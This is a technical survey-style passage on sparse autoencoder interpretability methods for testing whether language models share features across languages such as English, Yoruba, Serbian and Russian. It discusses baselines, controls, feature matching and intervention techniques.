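The random-direction score is a floor that researchers can subtract. They would train the random-direction SAE on English, test it on Yoruba, and compute

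$$\frac{S_{H \to L} - S_{\text{random} \to L}}{S_{L \to L} - S_{\text{random} \to L}}$$

In the worked example with invented scores, relative reconstruction from English to Yoruba was 0.67 in the early layer (0.60/0.90) and 0.96 in the middle layer (0.86/0.90). If random directions scored 0.58 in both layers, the corrected figures would be 0.06 and 0.88. The correction would remove almost all of the apparent overlap in the early layer but leave most of the overlap in the middle layer.

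A good reconstruction score is also weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. An SAE trained on English could likewise reconstruct Yoruba activations well using a few common features and miss the rarer concepts that the languages share.

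### Untrained models

SAEs can reconstruct activations well even when the model has learned nothing. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-70m, a small English model, and on the same model before training, when its weights were still random. The SAEs reconstructed the outputs of each layer's attention and feed-forward parts, not the residual stream. They explained 80–90% of the variance in nearly all of these outputs in the trained model, and about the same share in the untrained one.

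Solinsky and Pakhomov calculate that if the untrained model's 512-entry vectors were pure noise, an SAE with 32 active features could explain only about 6% of their variance. That is too low, because an SAE can keep the 32 largest entries, which hold about a third of the variance in 512 random values. A third is still far below 80%. The remaining structure probably comes from the text, since common tokens recur often and an untrained model gives each one a similar vector every time, which an SAE can learn.

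Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, also found that SAEs often reconstructed the residual stream of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters about as well when the models' weights were random as when they were trained. The SAEs did far worse when the researchers gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector. Good reconstruction therefore seems to require consistent token vectors, but not a trained model.

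Neither study compared languages, and the results cast more doubt on own-language scores than on cross-language ones, because learning the vectors of common English tokens should not help an SAE reconstruct the vector for *omi*. To measure how much of a cross-language score comes from tokens and architecture alone, researchers would have to repeat the experiment on the untrained model, with an English-trained and a Yoruba-trained SAE at each layer. If relative reconstruction at layer 15 were 0.96 in the trained model and 0.60 in the untrained one, training would account for most of the overlap. If the untrained score were 0.90 instead, learned features would explain very little of the overlap. The comparison has to use variance explained because, as Heap and colleagues note, loss recovered is meaningless for a random model, which predicts badly with or without the SAE.

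Other measures do distinguish trained models from random ones. Features in the randomized models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures how strongly each feature entering part of a layer affects each feature leaving it, and finds far fewer strong connections in trained networks than in networks with re-initialized weights. A good cross-language score is therefore more convincing if the English features active on Yoruba text respond to many different tokens.

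### A few directions common to all text

Delisle and Tan showed that a single direction that depends little on the text can hold most of the variance in a model's activations. Its share changes with depth, which can distort comparisons of reconstruction across layers. In Pythia-1.4B, it held 93–94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the last layer.

Suppose both SAEs reconstruct this direction perfectly. Outside it, the English-trained SAE explains 70% of the Yoruba variance at every layer, and the Yoruba-trained SAE explains 80%. The scores would then be:

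| | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in the dominant direction | 93% | 11% |
| English-trained SAE | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Yoruba-trained SAE | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Relative reconstruction | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Relative reconstruction outside the direction | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The fall from 0.99 to 0.89 has nothing to do with language, although it resembles the late drop that the three-stage account predicts. The fall disappears when only the variance outside the direction is scored.

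The size of the problem varies among published SAEs. Delisle and Tan divided the share of variance left unexplained outside the dominant direction by the share left unexplained overall. The median ratio was 1.02–1.05 for Gemma Scope and Llama-Scope, 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, and 98.8 for Qwen-Scope. In the Qwen-Scope layers they tested further, excluding the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths lowered the ratio to about 1.03.

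Researchers who train their own SAEs can remove the direction from the activations first and add it back to the output. This reduced the error outside the direction by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1–5% in the other models. On tokens with extreme values, the standard SAEs for three of the models used about 63 of their 64 active features to help rebuild that direction.

The part outside the direction still includes information about position, punctuation and the identity of the language, as well as meaning. Shuffling the words of each Yoruba sentence is a broader test, because it keeps the words and sentence length but destroys most of the sentence's meaning. If relative reconstruction is as high on shuffled text as on normal text, the score depends little on sentence meaning, although it could still reflect the meanings of single words.

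In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) used a more extreme version. They ran random token sequences through models and counted the features active on more than 10% of them, which they call fake features. Removing such features from an English dictionary before scoring it on Yoruba would show how much they contribute to the score.

A lower score on shuffled text is harder to interpret, since any SAE may reconstruct unusual input poorly. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on simple stories without spelling mistakes, then gave it text with a typo in every word. An SAE at layer 6 activated nearly 30% more distinct features on this text than on clean text. A test with shuffled text therefore needs a Yoruba-trained SAE for comparison, and a count of active features for both SAEs.

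### Text in the wrong language

An "English" corpus usually contains other languages. *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2022) found that even if less than 1% of a large corpus is not English, that can be hundreds of millions of tokens. The more text a model had seen in a language, the better it did in that language.

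Foreign text could help an SAE in the same way, but the effect is probably small for Yoruba. If 1% of a 500-million-token corpus were not English, and a thousandth of that were Yoruba, the SAE would see 5,000 Yoruba tokens. Foreign text may have helped French more, since Brinkmann and colleagues trained their SAE on The Pile, which includes European Parliament proceedings in French, German, Dutch and Finnish. This could be part of why French reached 0.929, but it cannot explain the whole ranking, because Indonesian, which is not a European Parliament language, scored higher (0.921) than Finnish (0.858).

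The obvious control is to run a language detector over the SAE's training text, delete whatever it flags, and retrain. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) describes a language-detector audit of 5,000 lines from each of several single-language corpora. English made up 0.08% of the French lines and 1.54% of the Swahili ones. English in a low-resource corpus would also inflate the result of the reverse test, by helping a Yoruba-trained SAE reconstruct English. One detector may not be enough, because detectors give conflicting results for small languages.

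Filtering out whole documents or lines still leaves English names and loanwords inside Yoruba sentences. Suppose these words, together with digits and punctuation, account for 20% of the variance, and the English dictionary reconstructs them as well as the Yoruba dictionary does. If the English dictionary does 80% as well on everything else, relative reconstruction is 0.84. Researchers could score only the tokens that never occur in English text, but activations also carry information from earlier tokens, so a name would still affect the words after it. Dropping every sentence that contains an English name avoids this carryover.

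A strict rule against tokens shared with English is hard to apply to Yoruba. Tokenizers cut many Yoruba words into short pieces that also occur in English words, so the rule might leave little text. Amharic and Tibetan would be cleaner cases because they have their own scripts, which their writers usually use for foreign names too.

### A model that barely knows the language

A model that has learned little Yoruba may produce crude activations, made up of general features for foreign text and a few features for fragments it recognizes. English and Yoruba dictionaries might both reconstruct these easily, giving a ratio near 1. Such a ratio would explain little, because the model can do little in the language. Gemma 2 2B, for example, answered science questions in Malayalam at about chance level.

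The typo experiment suggests the opposite, that unfamiliar text makes activations more complicated. But English with typos is still mostly recognizable to a model trained on English, unlike a language that barely appears in its training data.

Researchers could help settle this with an invented language. They would replace each Yoruba word with a made-up word of about the same number of tokens, consistently across the SAE's training text and the test sentences. This would keep Yoruba's word order and word frequencies, but the model would know none of the words. They would then train one SAE on the invented text and compare it with the English-trained SAE. If relative reconstruction were as high as for real Yoruba, the original score would not depend on the model's knowledge of Yoruba words.

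### How much SAEs depend on their training text

Two corpora in the same language can produce quite different dictionaries. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares two SAEs for the small model Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. The researchers trained one on The Pile and the other on chatbot conversations, both mostly in English, with identical settings and 400 million tokens each.

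| Training text | Test text | Variance explained | Active features per token | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Conversations | 81.2% | 57 | 0.39 |
| The Pile | Conversations | 75.4% | 75 | 0.50 |
| The Pile | The Pile | 80.8% | 63 | 0.28 |
| Conversations | The Pile | 74.2% | 71 | 0.62 |

Relative reconstruction is 0.93 from The Pile to conversations and 0.92 in the other direction. These figures are a useful benchmark for comparing languages. If an English-trained SAE reached 0.92 on Yoruba, the missing 0.08 could come entirely from differences in topic and style. The researchers trained only one SAE per corpus, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be noise.

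The two SAEs differed more on the "refusal direction" than in their overall scores. This direction is the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 features to approximate it as well as a single feature from the conversation SAE did. The researchers suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in The Pile for an SAE to devote a feature to them. Concepts that appear mostly in Yoruba text would likewise be too rare in an English corpus. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* also reports that SAE features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable transferred inconsistently to new kinds of questions.

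Training text can also affect how reproducible a dictionary is. Cho and colleagues found that in Pythia 2.8B, SAEs with different seeds shared 29% of their features when trained on text the model had generated, and 13% when trained on FLAN, a set of instructions and answers unlike the model's training data. If unfamiliar text causes the lower overlap, dictionaries trained on a low-resource language may be especially unstable. In most of their other models, however, ordinary web text gave results at least as stable as model-generated text.

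### Poor scores despite shared features

A constant offset between languages can hide content they share. *Multilingual Steering by Design* cites 2022 work by Chang and colleagues on XLM-R, an older multilingual model, in which languages occupied roughly parallel subspaces separated by a vector for each language. In the toy dictionary with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, an SAE with $k = 1$ reconstructs the English activation $(3, 4)$ exactly from the third direction. Suppose Yoruba represents the same content with an added offset of $(6, 0)$. The activation is then $(9, 4)$, and the encoder computes 9, 4 and 8.6 for the three directions. The SAE keeps only the largest value, 9, and returns $(9, 0)$, so the third feature, which represented the content in English, is no longer active.

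To prevent this, researchers can shift the Yoruba activations to the English mean before the SAE processes them, then reverse the shift in the output.

Thresholds learned from English text can have a similar effect. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 4 and a typical strength of 5 on English text. If it is 22% weaker on Yoruba, its strength is 3.9, so the SAE sets it to zero. Differences of this size are plausible, since Sin and colleagues measured gaps of up to 26% between their higher- and lower-resource groups.

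The control keeps the English directions fixed and retrains only the encoder and thresholds on Yoruba text. This shows how much of the Yoruba variance the English directions can explain when the SAE selects them well. An SAE with random directions needs the same retraining, because a better encoder will raise its score too.

Strong language-specific features can also lower a score. If 60% of the variance comes from Yoruba word forms that the English dictionary misses, and the dictionary explains 90% of the remaining 40%, its total score is 0.36. Researchers could exclude the Yoruba-specific directions, but choosing them based on where the English dictionary fails would guarantee a good result.

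Researchers could use parallel text as a more independent way to find the part of an activation that carries meaning. They could average the activations in each sentence and fit a linear map from the Malagasy averages to those of the Yoruba translations. On new sentences, the part of the Yoruba average that the map predicts should mostly reflect content, and they could score the English dictionary on that part alone. The map allows the two languages to use different directions, so this method does not assume the result it is testing.

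### Which controls matter most

Scoring reconstruction outside the dominant direction should come first, because it needs no new SAEs and affects every later comparison. Comparing against an untrained model should come next, because this keeps the text, tokenizer, dictionary width and any foreign text in the corpus the same, and removes only what the model has learned. This comparison could mislead on its own, since a trained model may have a dominant direction that an untrained one lacks.

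The comparison with the invented language is most useful when the model is weak in the language under study. Filtering and removing shared tokens matter more for French or Nigerian Pidgin than for Tibetan. If the first scores are poor, shifting the means and retraining the encoder are the most useful checks.

If, after all these controls, the English dictionary still reconstructs Yoruba nearly as well as the Yoruba dictionary does, this would be strong evidence that training led the model to represent much of the content of Yoruba text along directions it also uses for English. A shared direction could still have different meanings in the two languages, such as representing floods in English and marking questions in Yoruba. A Malagasy dictionary might also reconstruct Yoruba just as well.

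## Whether two languages share the same features

A reconstruction score describes a whole dictionary, so researchers have to compare individual features to find out whether English and Yoruba share a particular one, such as a feature for floods. They can train one SAE per language and match the features of the two dictionaries, or use one SAE for both languages and compare which features are active.

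### Matching two dictionaries

Two SAEs list their features in arbitrary order, so feature 512 of an English-trained SAE has nothing to do with feature 512 of a Yoruba-trained one. If both SAEs come from the same layer of the same model, their directions lie in the same space, and the cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar they are:

$$\cos(d_i, d'_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert\,\lVert d'_j \rVert}$$

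Suppose two English features and two Yoruba features have these similarities:

| | Yoruba A | Yoruba B |
|---|---|---|
| English 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| English 2 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

If each English feature takes its nearest neighbor, both take Yoruba A. One-to-one assignment prevents this by choosing the pairing $\pi$ with the highest total similarity:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_i \cos\left(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)}\right)$$

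Pairing 1 with A and 2 with B gives 1.20, while pairing 1 with B and 2 with A gives 1.65. The second pairing scores higher, and both of its pairs are close. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every one.

Similar directions don't guarantee similar meaning, so a second measure uses parallel text. Let $a_{is}$ be the highest strength of English feature $i$ on any token of English sentence $s$, and let $b_{js}$ be the same for Yoruba feature $j$ on the translation. Their correlation is

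$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_s (a_{is} - \bar a_i)(b_{js} - \bar b_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_s (a_{is} - \bar a_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_s (b_{js} - \bar b_j)^2}}$$

Correlation also works for features of separately trained language models, whose directions are not comparable. If two features have a high cosine but a low correlation, the model would be using nearly the same direction for different content, such as floods in English and questions in Yoruba. A high correlation with a low cosine would suggest that the model represents the same content separately in each language.

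Rare features can match by accident. If an English feature and a Yoruba feature are each active on only one of 1,000 sentences, they have a one in 1,000 chance of both being active on the same sentence, which gives a correlation of 1. With 5,000 such features in the Yoruba dictionary, each rare English feature would have about five perfect matches by chance. Requiring activity on at least five sentences makes perfect accidental matches extremely unlikely, but it also excludes many features, because collections of parallel sentences are small.

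### How well dictionaries match within one language

Even two SAEs trained on the same text match poorly. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed. They matched features one-to-one, first by encoder directions and then by decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if both gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For SAEs with 131,000 features on one feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared. For a much smaller model, Pythia 160M, 42% were shared. Matching each feature to its nearest neighbor gave almost the same result, so the one-to-one rule doesn't explain the low overlap.

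The overlap between an English and a Yoruba SAE should therefore be compared with the overlap between two SAEs trained on the same language, not with 100%. Suppose two English SAEs share 30% of their features, two Yoruba SAEs share 20%, and an English and a Yoruba SAE share 15%. The overlap across languages is then half of the overlap between the English SAEs and three quarters of the overlap between the Yoruba SAEs.

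How well two English SAEs with different seeds agree depends on their settings, so researchers have to measure this baseline for their own SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs agreed less when they had wider dictionaries or more active features, and more when they were trained longer or used an L1 penalty instead of TopK. The two English SAEs should also be trained on different samples of text, because an English and a Yoruba SAE differ in their text as well as their seed.

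The baseline also changes with depth. Agreement between seeds was nearly constant across the middle layers but lower in the early layers and the last layer. English and Yoruba features could therefore match more often in the middle layers than at either end, as the three-stage account predicts, even if language made no difference. Dividing by the baseline at each layer would remove this effect.

Using the same seed for both languages would create the opposite problem. Some features might match only because both SAEs started from the same directions. According to Paulo and Belrose, every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, which probably contributed to Balagansky and colleagues' earlier finding that features change little between layers.

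A feature that one SAE finds and another misses may still exist in the model. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a given SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many unmatched features were easy to interpret, and the features that activated least often were the least likely to have a match. Before concluding that English lacks a Yoruba feature, researchers should search several SAEs trained on English, especially if the feature is rarely active.

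### Comparing active features in one SAE

Running both languages through a single SAE avoids the matching problem, because feature 512 is then the same feature in both. Researchers collect the set $A$ of features active on an English sentence and the set $B$ active on its translation, and often compute the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If the English sentence activates features 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the Yoruba one activates 3, 4, 5 and 6, they share two of six features, so $J$ is 0.33. $J$ is lower than the share of each sentence's features that also appear in the other, which is 50% here and equals $2J/(1+J)$ whenever the two sets are the same size.

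The index cannot reach 1 when the two sets differ in size. If one sentence activates 645 features and its translation activates 90, $J$ cannot exceed 0.14, even if all 90 are among the 645.

The SAE's training text can also bias the comparison. An SAE trained only on English has no examples from which to learn a feature for a Yoruba verb form. When it processes Yoruba, it can activate only the features it learned from English, so the two languages may seem to share more features than they do. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) nevertheless found features that strongly favor one language in Gemma Scope, whose training text was mostly English. For most of the ten languages tested at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, one feature favored the language much more strongly than the others did. A low-resource language may have other features of its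 own that an SAE trained mostly on English never learned.

### Features active in many languages

Tiny Aya is a better test in this respect, because its SAEs were trained on balanced text in 61 languages. In a July 2026 post for Cohere Labs, Farseen Shaikh and his teammates sorted the 16,384 features at layer 28 of 36 by the languages and scripts in which they were active on parallel text. They classed a feature as language-specific if at least 60% of its activity was in one language, as script-specific if at least half was in one script, and as universal if its activity was spread widely across scripts. In the version of the model that isn't specialized for a region, 76% of features were universal, 6% script-specific and 1.4% language-specific. Most of the rest were mixed.

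Shaikh and his teammates first counted 941 language-specific features, 752 of them Irish. The count was this high because languages activate different numbers of features per token (143 in English, but 645 in Irish). Suppose a feature accounts for 0.1% of all feature activity in both English and Irish. Over 1,000 tokens of each, it is active 143 times in English and 645 times in Irish. Irish then has 82% of the feature's activity in the two languages, although the feature is equally important in both. After the team corrected for this by giving each language the same total activity, 226 language-specific features remained. Irish and Welsh still accounted for 52% of them, and 40 of the 61 languages had one or none. TopK SAEs, such as those Andrylie and colleagues used, avoid the problem of unequal activation.

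Shaikh and his teammates don't know why the numbers differ so much. Tokenization is unlikely to be the main reason, since languages that the tokenizer splits more finely, if anything, activated slightly fewer features per token. More active features also don't indicate better performance. In 30 Thai answers, the Thai features were about as active when the model invented facts as when it answered well, although a sample this small could miss a weak relationship.

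The 76% figure probably overstates how much the languages share. A feature that serves only one language reduces the SAE's error on about one training token in 61, so a dictionary of limited width will favor features useful in many languages. The SAEs also activated more features per token in testing than in training, and the team notes that some of the weak extra features may count as universal because they are active everywhere. The count excludes the six African languages that were missing from the SAEs' training text. Since Tiny Aya's designers aimed to balance languages, the result is weak evidence about models trained mostly on English.

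"Universal" here means active in many languages, which is not the same as active on the same content. Parallel text allows a stricter test. For each feature, researchers can compute

$$\text{lift} = \frac{P(\text{active on the Yoruba sentence} \mid \text{active on the English one})}{P(\text{active on the Yoruba sentence})}$$

Suppose that in 1,000 pairs of translated sentences, a flood feature is active on ten English sentences and ten Yoruba sentences, including both sentences in seven pairs. It is active on 70% of the Yoruba translations of those ten English sentences but only 1% of all the Yoruba sentences, so its lift is 0.7/0.01, or 70. A comma feature that is active on 900 sentences in each language, including both sentences in 810 pairs, has a lift of 0.9/0.9, or 1. Both features could count as universal in Tiny Aya, but only the flood feature is evidence of shared meaning.

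### The same content in different scripts and languages

Serbian speakers write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, so researchers can change a sentence's tokens without changing its words. Karne (2026) ran 30 Serbian sentences in both scripts through five Gemma 3 models in *One Language, Two Scripts*. The two versions shared no tokens, yet their active features had an average Jaccard index of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences in the two scripts. Overlap between the two versions rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest, while overlap between unrelated sentences fell.

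A larger study, Karne's *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), added Russian and used 300 sentences from FLORES+. For each one, Karne took the features active on the last token in Gemma 3 27B and averaged the overlap across all layers:

| Comparison | Mean Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Serbian sentence in Latin and Cyrillic | 0.73 |
| English sentence and an English paraphrase | 0.63 |
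| Serbian and Russian translations, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| English sentence and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| English sentence and an unrelated Russian one | 0.13 |

The English and Russian paraphrases differ in language, script and wording, so their overlap is the best evidence here of shared meaning. The overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. These SAEs activate 10 to 20 features at a time. If each sentence activates 15, the two paraphrases share about eight features on average and 11 at the peak, while unrelated sentences share three or four.

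The comparison with unrelated sentences excludes features that are active at the end of any sentence, which matters because most sentences end in the same full stop. But it doesn't fully separate a sentence's meaning from its topic. If the original is about skiing and the unrelated sentence is about politics, a feature for sports would raise the overlap between paraphrases even if the model had lost the details. Comparing two different sentences about skiing would give a higher baseline.

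English and Russian are both high-resource languages. Serbian accounts for only about 0.2–0.27% of pages in Common Crawl, compared with 6–7% for Russian, but the two languages are closely related. Their overlap of 0.50 may therefore be higher than the overlap between Yoruba and English would be.

### When a feature misses its own topic

Many researchers rely on short labels that a language model writes after reading the examples on which a feature is most active. Karne tested whether features with such labels respond to the same content in Serbian. The test included features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and had a label about content, such as "diseases and conditions". The miss rate is the share of cases in which such a feature was inactive on another version of the same sentence:

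| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian translation | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the average for Serbian was 30.1%, about four times the English rate. A layer 40 feature labeled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian in Latin script, but not in Serbian in Cyrillic script.

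The fourfold gap is partly a result of how Karne selected the features. Each had to be active on the English original and the Russian paraphrase, which makes it more likely to be active on other English and Russian versions. The paper therefore treats the size of the gap as an upper bound. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, because neither was used to select features. Cyrillic had 1.35 times as many misses as Latin at layer 53 and almost the same number at layer 16. Since the words are identical, the difference must come from how the model handles the script, and Karne suggests that the model saw less Serbian text in Cyrillic.

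A miss may also be a somewhat weaker response in Serbian that falls below the feature's threshold and so looks like a complete failure. Comparing response strengths before the threshold is applied would show how many misses are near misses. Karne adds that a more general feature might be active instead, such as one for sport rather than one for Olympic athletes.

About 70% of the features still responded in Serbian at layer 53. This is fairly good evidence that features shared by English and Russian often extend to a language with much less text. It is also a reason to test English-based labels in that language before trusting them. For example, a monitor that relies on a feature for violent content could miss some of that content in Serbian.

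### Toxic text in several languages

A feature can also be useful for the same task in two languages. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, recorded which Gemma Scope features were active on toxic and harmless texts and trained simple classifiers on them. They then applied classifiers trained on English to other languages and compared the 20 most important features in each language with the English ones. The scores for Gemma 2 9B are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms:

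| Test language | English-trained classifier | Classifier trained on the test language | Jaccard index of top 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.888 | 0.973 | 0.237 |
| Spanish | 0.768 | 0.926 | 0.212 |
| German | 0.710 | 0.945 | 0.098 |
| Chinese | 0.592 | 0.856 | 0.061 |

An index of 0.237 means that about eight of the 20 features were the same, and 0.061 means about two. The Russian result shows that a classifier can transfer well even when most of the top features differ. If the scores are averages over the two classes, as elsewhere in the paper, guessing would give about 0.5, so the Chinese classifier hardly transferred.

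The low overlap is weak evidence that the languages use different features. The classifiers could use thousands of features, and when several are active on the same texts, small differences in the data can affect which one gets the most weight. Two classifiers trained on separate samples of English might also differ in many of their top 20 features. Without that comparison, it is unclear how low an overlap of 0.237 is.

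Much of the drop in scores may come from differences between the collections, such as what annotators counted as toxic, rather than from language. When Gallifant and colleagues translated the texts into English, the scores barely changed (0.593 for Chinese and 0.708 for German), although translation could also have softened some insults.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) repeated the test with far fewer features and 13 languages, including Amharic and Tatar. The researchers measured how much more often each feature was active on toxic texts than on harmless ones, and kept up to ten features with the largest difference. They flagged a text as toxic if any of these features was active on any token. In English, this gave an F1 score above 0.90 for both Qwen3 models they tested.

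With so few features, good transfer is better evidence that individual features work across languages. English features transferred well to Russian and French, less well to Arabic and Chinese, and particularly badly to Amharic. The top features also overlapped most between European languages and in the middle layers. Amharic has little text on the web, is distant from English, and uses a different script, so the result cannot show which of these made transfer difficult.

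### SAEs trained to align languages

An SAE can also learn to give different languages the same features, which makes overlap much harder to interpret. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, had five models solve school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. They kept the problems that a model solved in all six and trained two TopK SAEs at each chosen layer. One was an ordinary SAE. The other, the geometry-invariant SAE, had an extra term in its loss:

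$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_i \log \frac{\sum_{j \in P_i} e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the feature strengths for activations $i$ and $j$, divided by 0.1, and $P_i$ contains the other activations from the same problem as $i$. The term is small when activations from the same problem have similar features, whatever their language.

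High overlap in this SAE is partly a product of its training. Suppose the model represents a problem along one direction in English and another in Chinese. The SAE's encoder can add the two directions to produce a single feature that is active for either language, so the languages would share a feature in the SAE that they don't share in the model. The reconstruction error penalizes this because the decoder has only one direction per feature, but the extra loss term rewards it.

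The ordinary SAE had no such reward, so it provides better evidence. Its results varied enormously between models. The table gives the percentage of the 128 active features that two languages shared, as a range across layers:

| Model | Ordinary SAE | Geometry-invariant SAE | Training activations per feature, per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96% | 85–94% | 12 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 11–62% | 16–67% | 31 |
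| Qwen3 4B | 13–51% | 24–69% | 38 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 9–39% | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6% | 1–17% | 4 |

Bogdanov and Huang conclude that sharing depends strongly on the model. But the amount of SAE training data may also explain the differences. The last column, calculated from their totals, shows that the two models with the least sharing also had the least training data for their SAEs. With four or five activations per feature, an SAE may mostly learn details of particular texts, which would make languages look more separate than they are.

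Gemma's high figures have a different weakness. Bogdanov and Huang note that Gemma shares about 90% of its features regardless of the problem, so these features cannot represent the content of a particular problem. This may be partly because they trained the SAEs on activations with every entry scaled to a similar range, but ran them on unscaled activations in the main experiment, from which the shared percentages appear to come. If a few entries in Gemma's activations are very large, they could activate the same features on almost every token.

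To test whether the shared features are interchangeable, the researchers replaced their strengths in one language with those from another and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities per shared feature. This change was smaller with the geometry-invariant SAE than with the ordinary one at all 25 Qwen layers, at 14 of 37 layers in Llama and Phi, and at none of Gemma's 16. Yet a standard measure of similarity between the languages rose at nearly every layer in all five models.

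Even some of the improvements come from dividing by the number of shared features. At the last Llama layer, disruption per feature fell from 0.0126 to 0.0030, but the number of shared features rose from about 5 to 22, so total disruption was 0.066 both times. At the last layer tested in Qwen3 1.7B, total disruption really did improve, falling from about 0.68 to 0.18. However, all six languages are high-resource, and the most consistently shared features marked text such as the end of a sentence or the phrase that introduces an answer. The Qwen result is therefore better evidence that languages share ways of structuring an answer than that they share the steps of the calculation.

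## Whether the model uses the shared features

Two languages can share a feature that the model uses in only one of them. Later layers use only part of the information in an activation, and observing activations doesn't show which part. Testing whether the model uses a shared feature in both languages therefore requires intervening on that feature.

### Ablation, steering and patching

Ablation removes a feature. In the simplest version, researchers subtract the feature's contribution and leave the rest of the activation, including the SAE's error, as it was:

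$$x' = x - z_i d_i$$

Directional ablation removes everything along the feature's direction, whether or not the SAE attributes it to that feature. If $\hat d_i$ is the direction scaled to length one,

$$x' = x - (\hat d_i \cdot x)\,\hat d_i$$

Ablating an SAE feature can give very different results from directional ablation. In the toy dictionary with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, an SAE with $k = 1$ represents $(3, 4)$ using only the third direction. The first feature has a strength of zero, so ablating it changes nothing, but directional ablation along $(1, 0)$ turns the activation into $(0, 4)$.

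Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation: $x' = x + \alpha d_i$. If the output changes, later layers respond to the direction, but they may not normally rely on it, especially if $\alpha$ is far above any strength the feature reaches on ordinary text.

Patching copies an activation, or the strengths of some features, from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in". Copying activations from a run on "The Louvre is in" shows where the model represents the landmark, while copying them from an Italian version of the sentence shows where it represents the language. Copying from a failing run into a successful one tests whether the original activation was necessary, the reverse tests whether the copied activation is sufficient, and neither result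 implies the other.

If ablating a single feature has no effect on a prediction, that is weak evidence that the model ignores the feature. A model might use both a shared water feature and a Yoruba-only one to predict *omi* (water), with either being enough, so ablating one would leave the prediction intact. Other components can also compensate for an ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect.

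### Controls

Almost any large change to an activation can harm a model's output, so each intervention needs to be compared with an equally large change that is unrelated to the feature's content.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares its steering directions with three kinds of control: random directions of the same length, directions computed from examples with shuffled labels, and directions scaled to disturb unrelated prompts equally. The real directions shifted the target behavior by an average of 0.124 on the paper's scale, while the controls barely shifted it. But in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the rate of the story event under study by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two steering strengths. Researchers should therefore test many random directions rather than one.

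The usual control for ablation is to ablate a random set of the same size. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) draws its random neurons with five seeds. With SAEs, the random features should also match the chosen ones in how often and how strongly they are active, because most features are inactive on any given token. If 100 of 16,384 features are active on a token, a random set of 100 contains fewer than one of them on average, so ablating it does almost nothing.

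To check whether the content of a patch matters, researchers can copy activations from an unrelated sentence instead. Even a patch that changes the output as expected may mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that a direction can combine two unrelated parts, one that tracks a concept without affecting the output and one that affects the output but doesn't normally track the concept. Patching along this direction changes the output by a route the model doesn't normally use.

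Intervening on an SAE's features leaves its reconstruction error in place. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) found that ablating nearly all of the strongest transcoder features sometimes left the output unchanged, and partly attributed this to information in the error.

### Grammatical features in 23 languages

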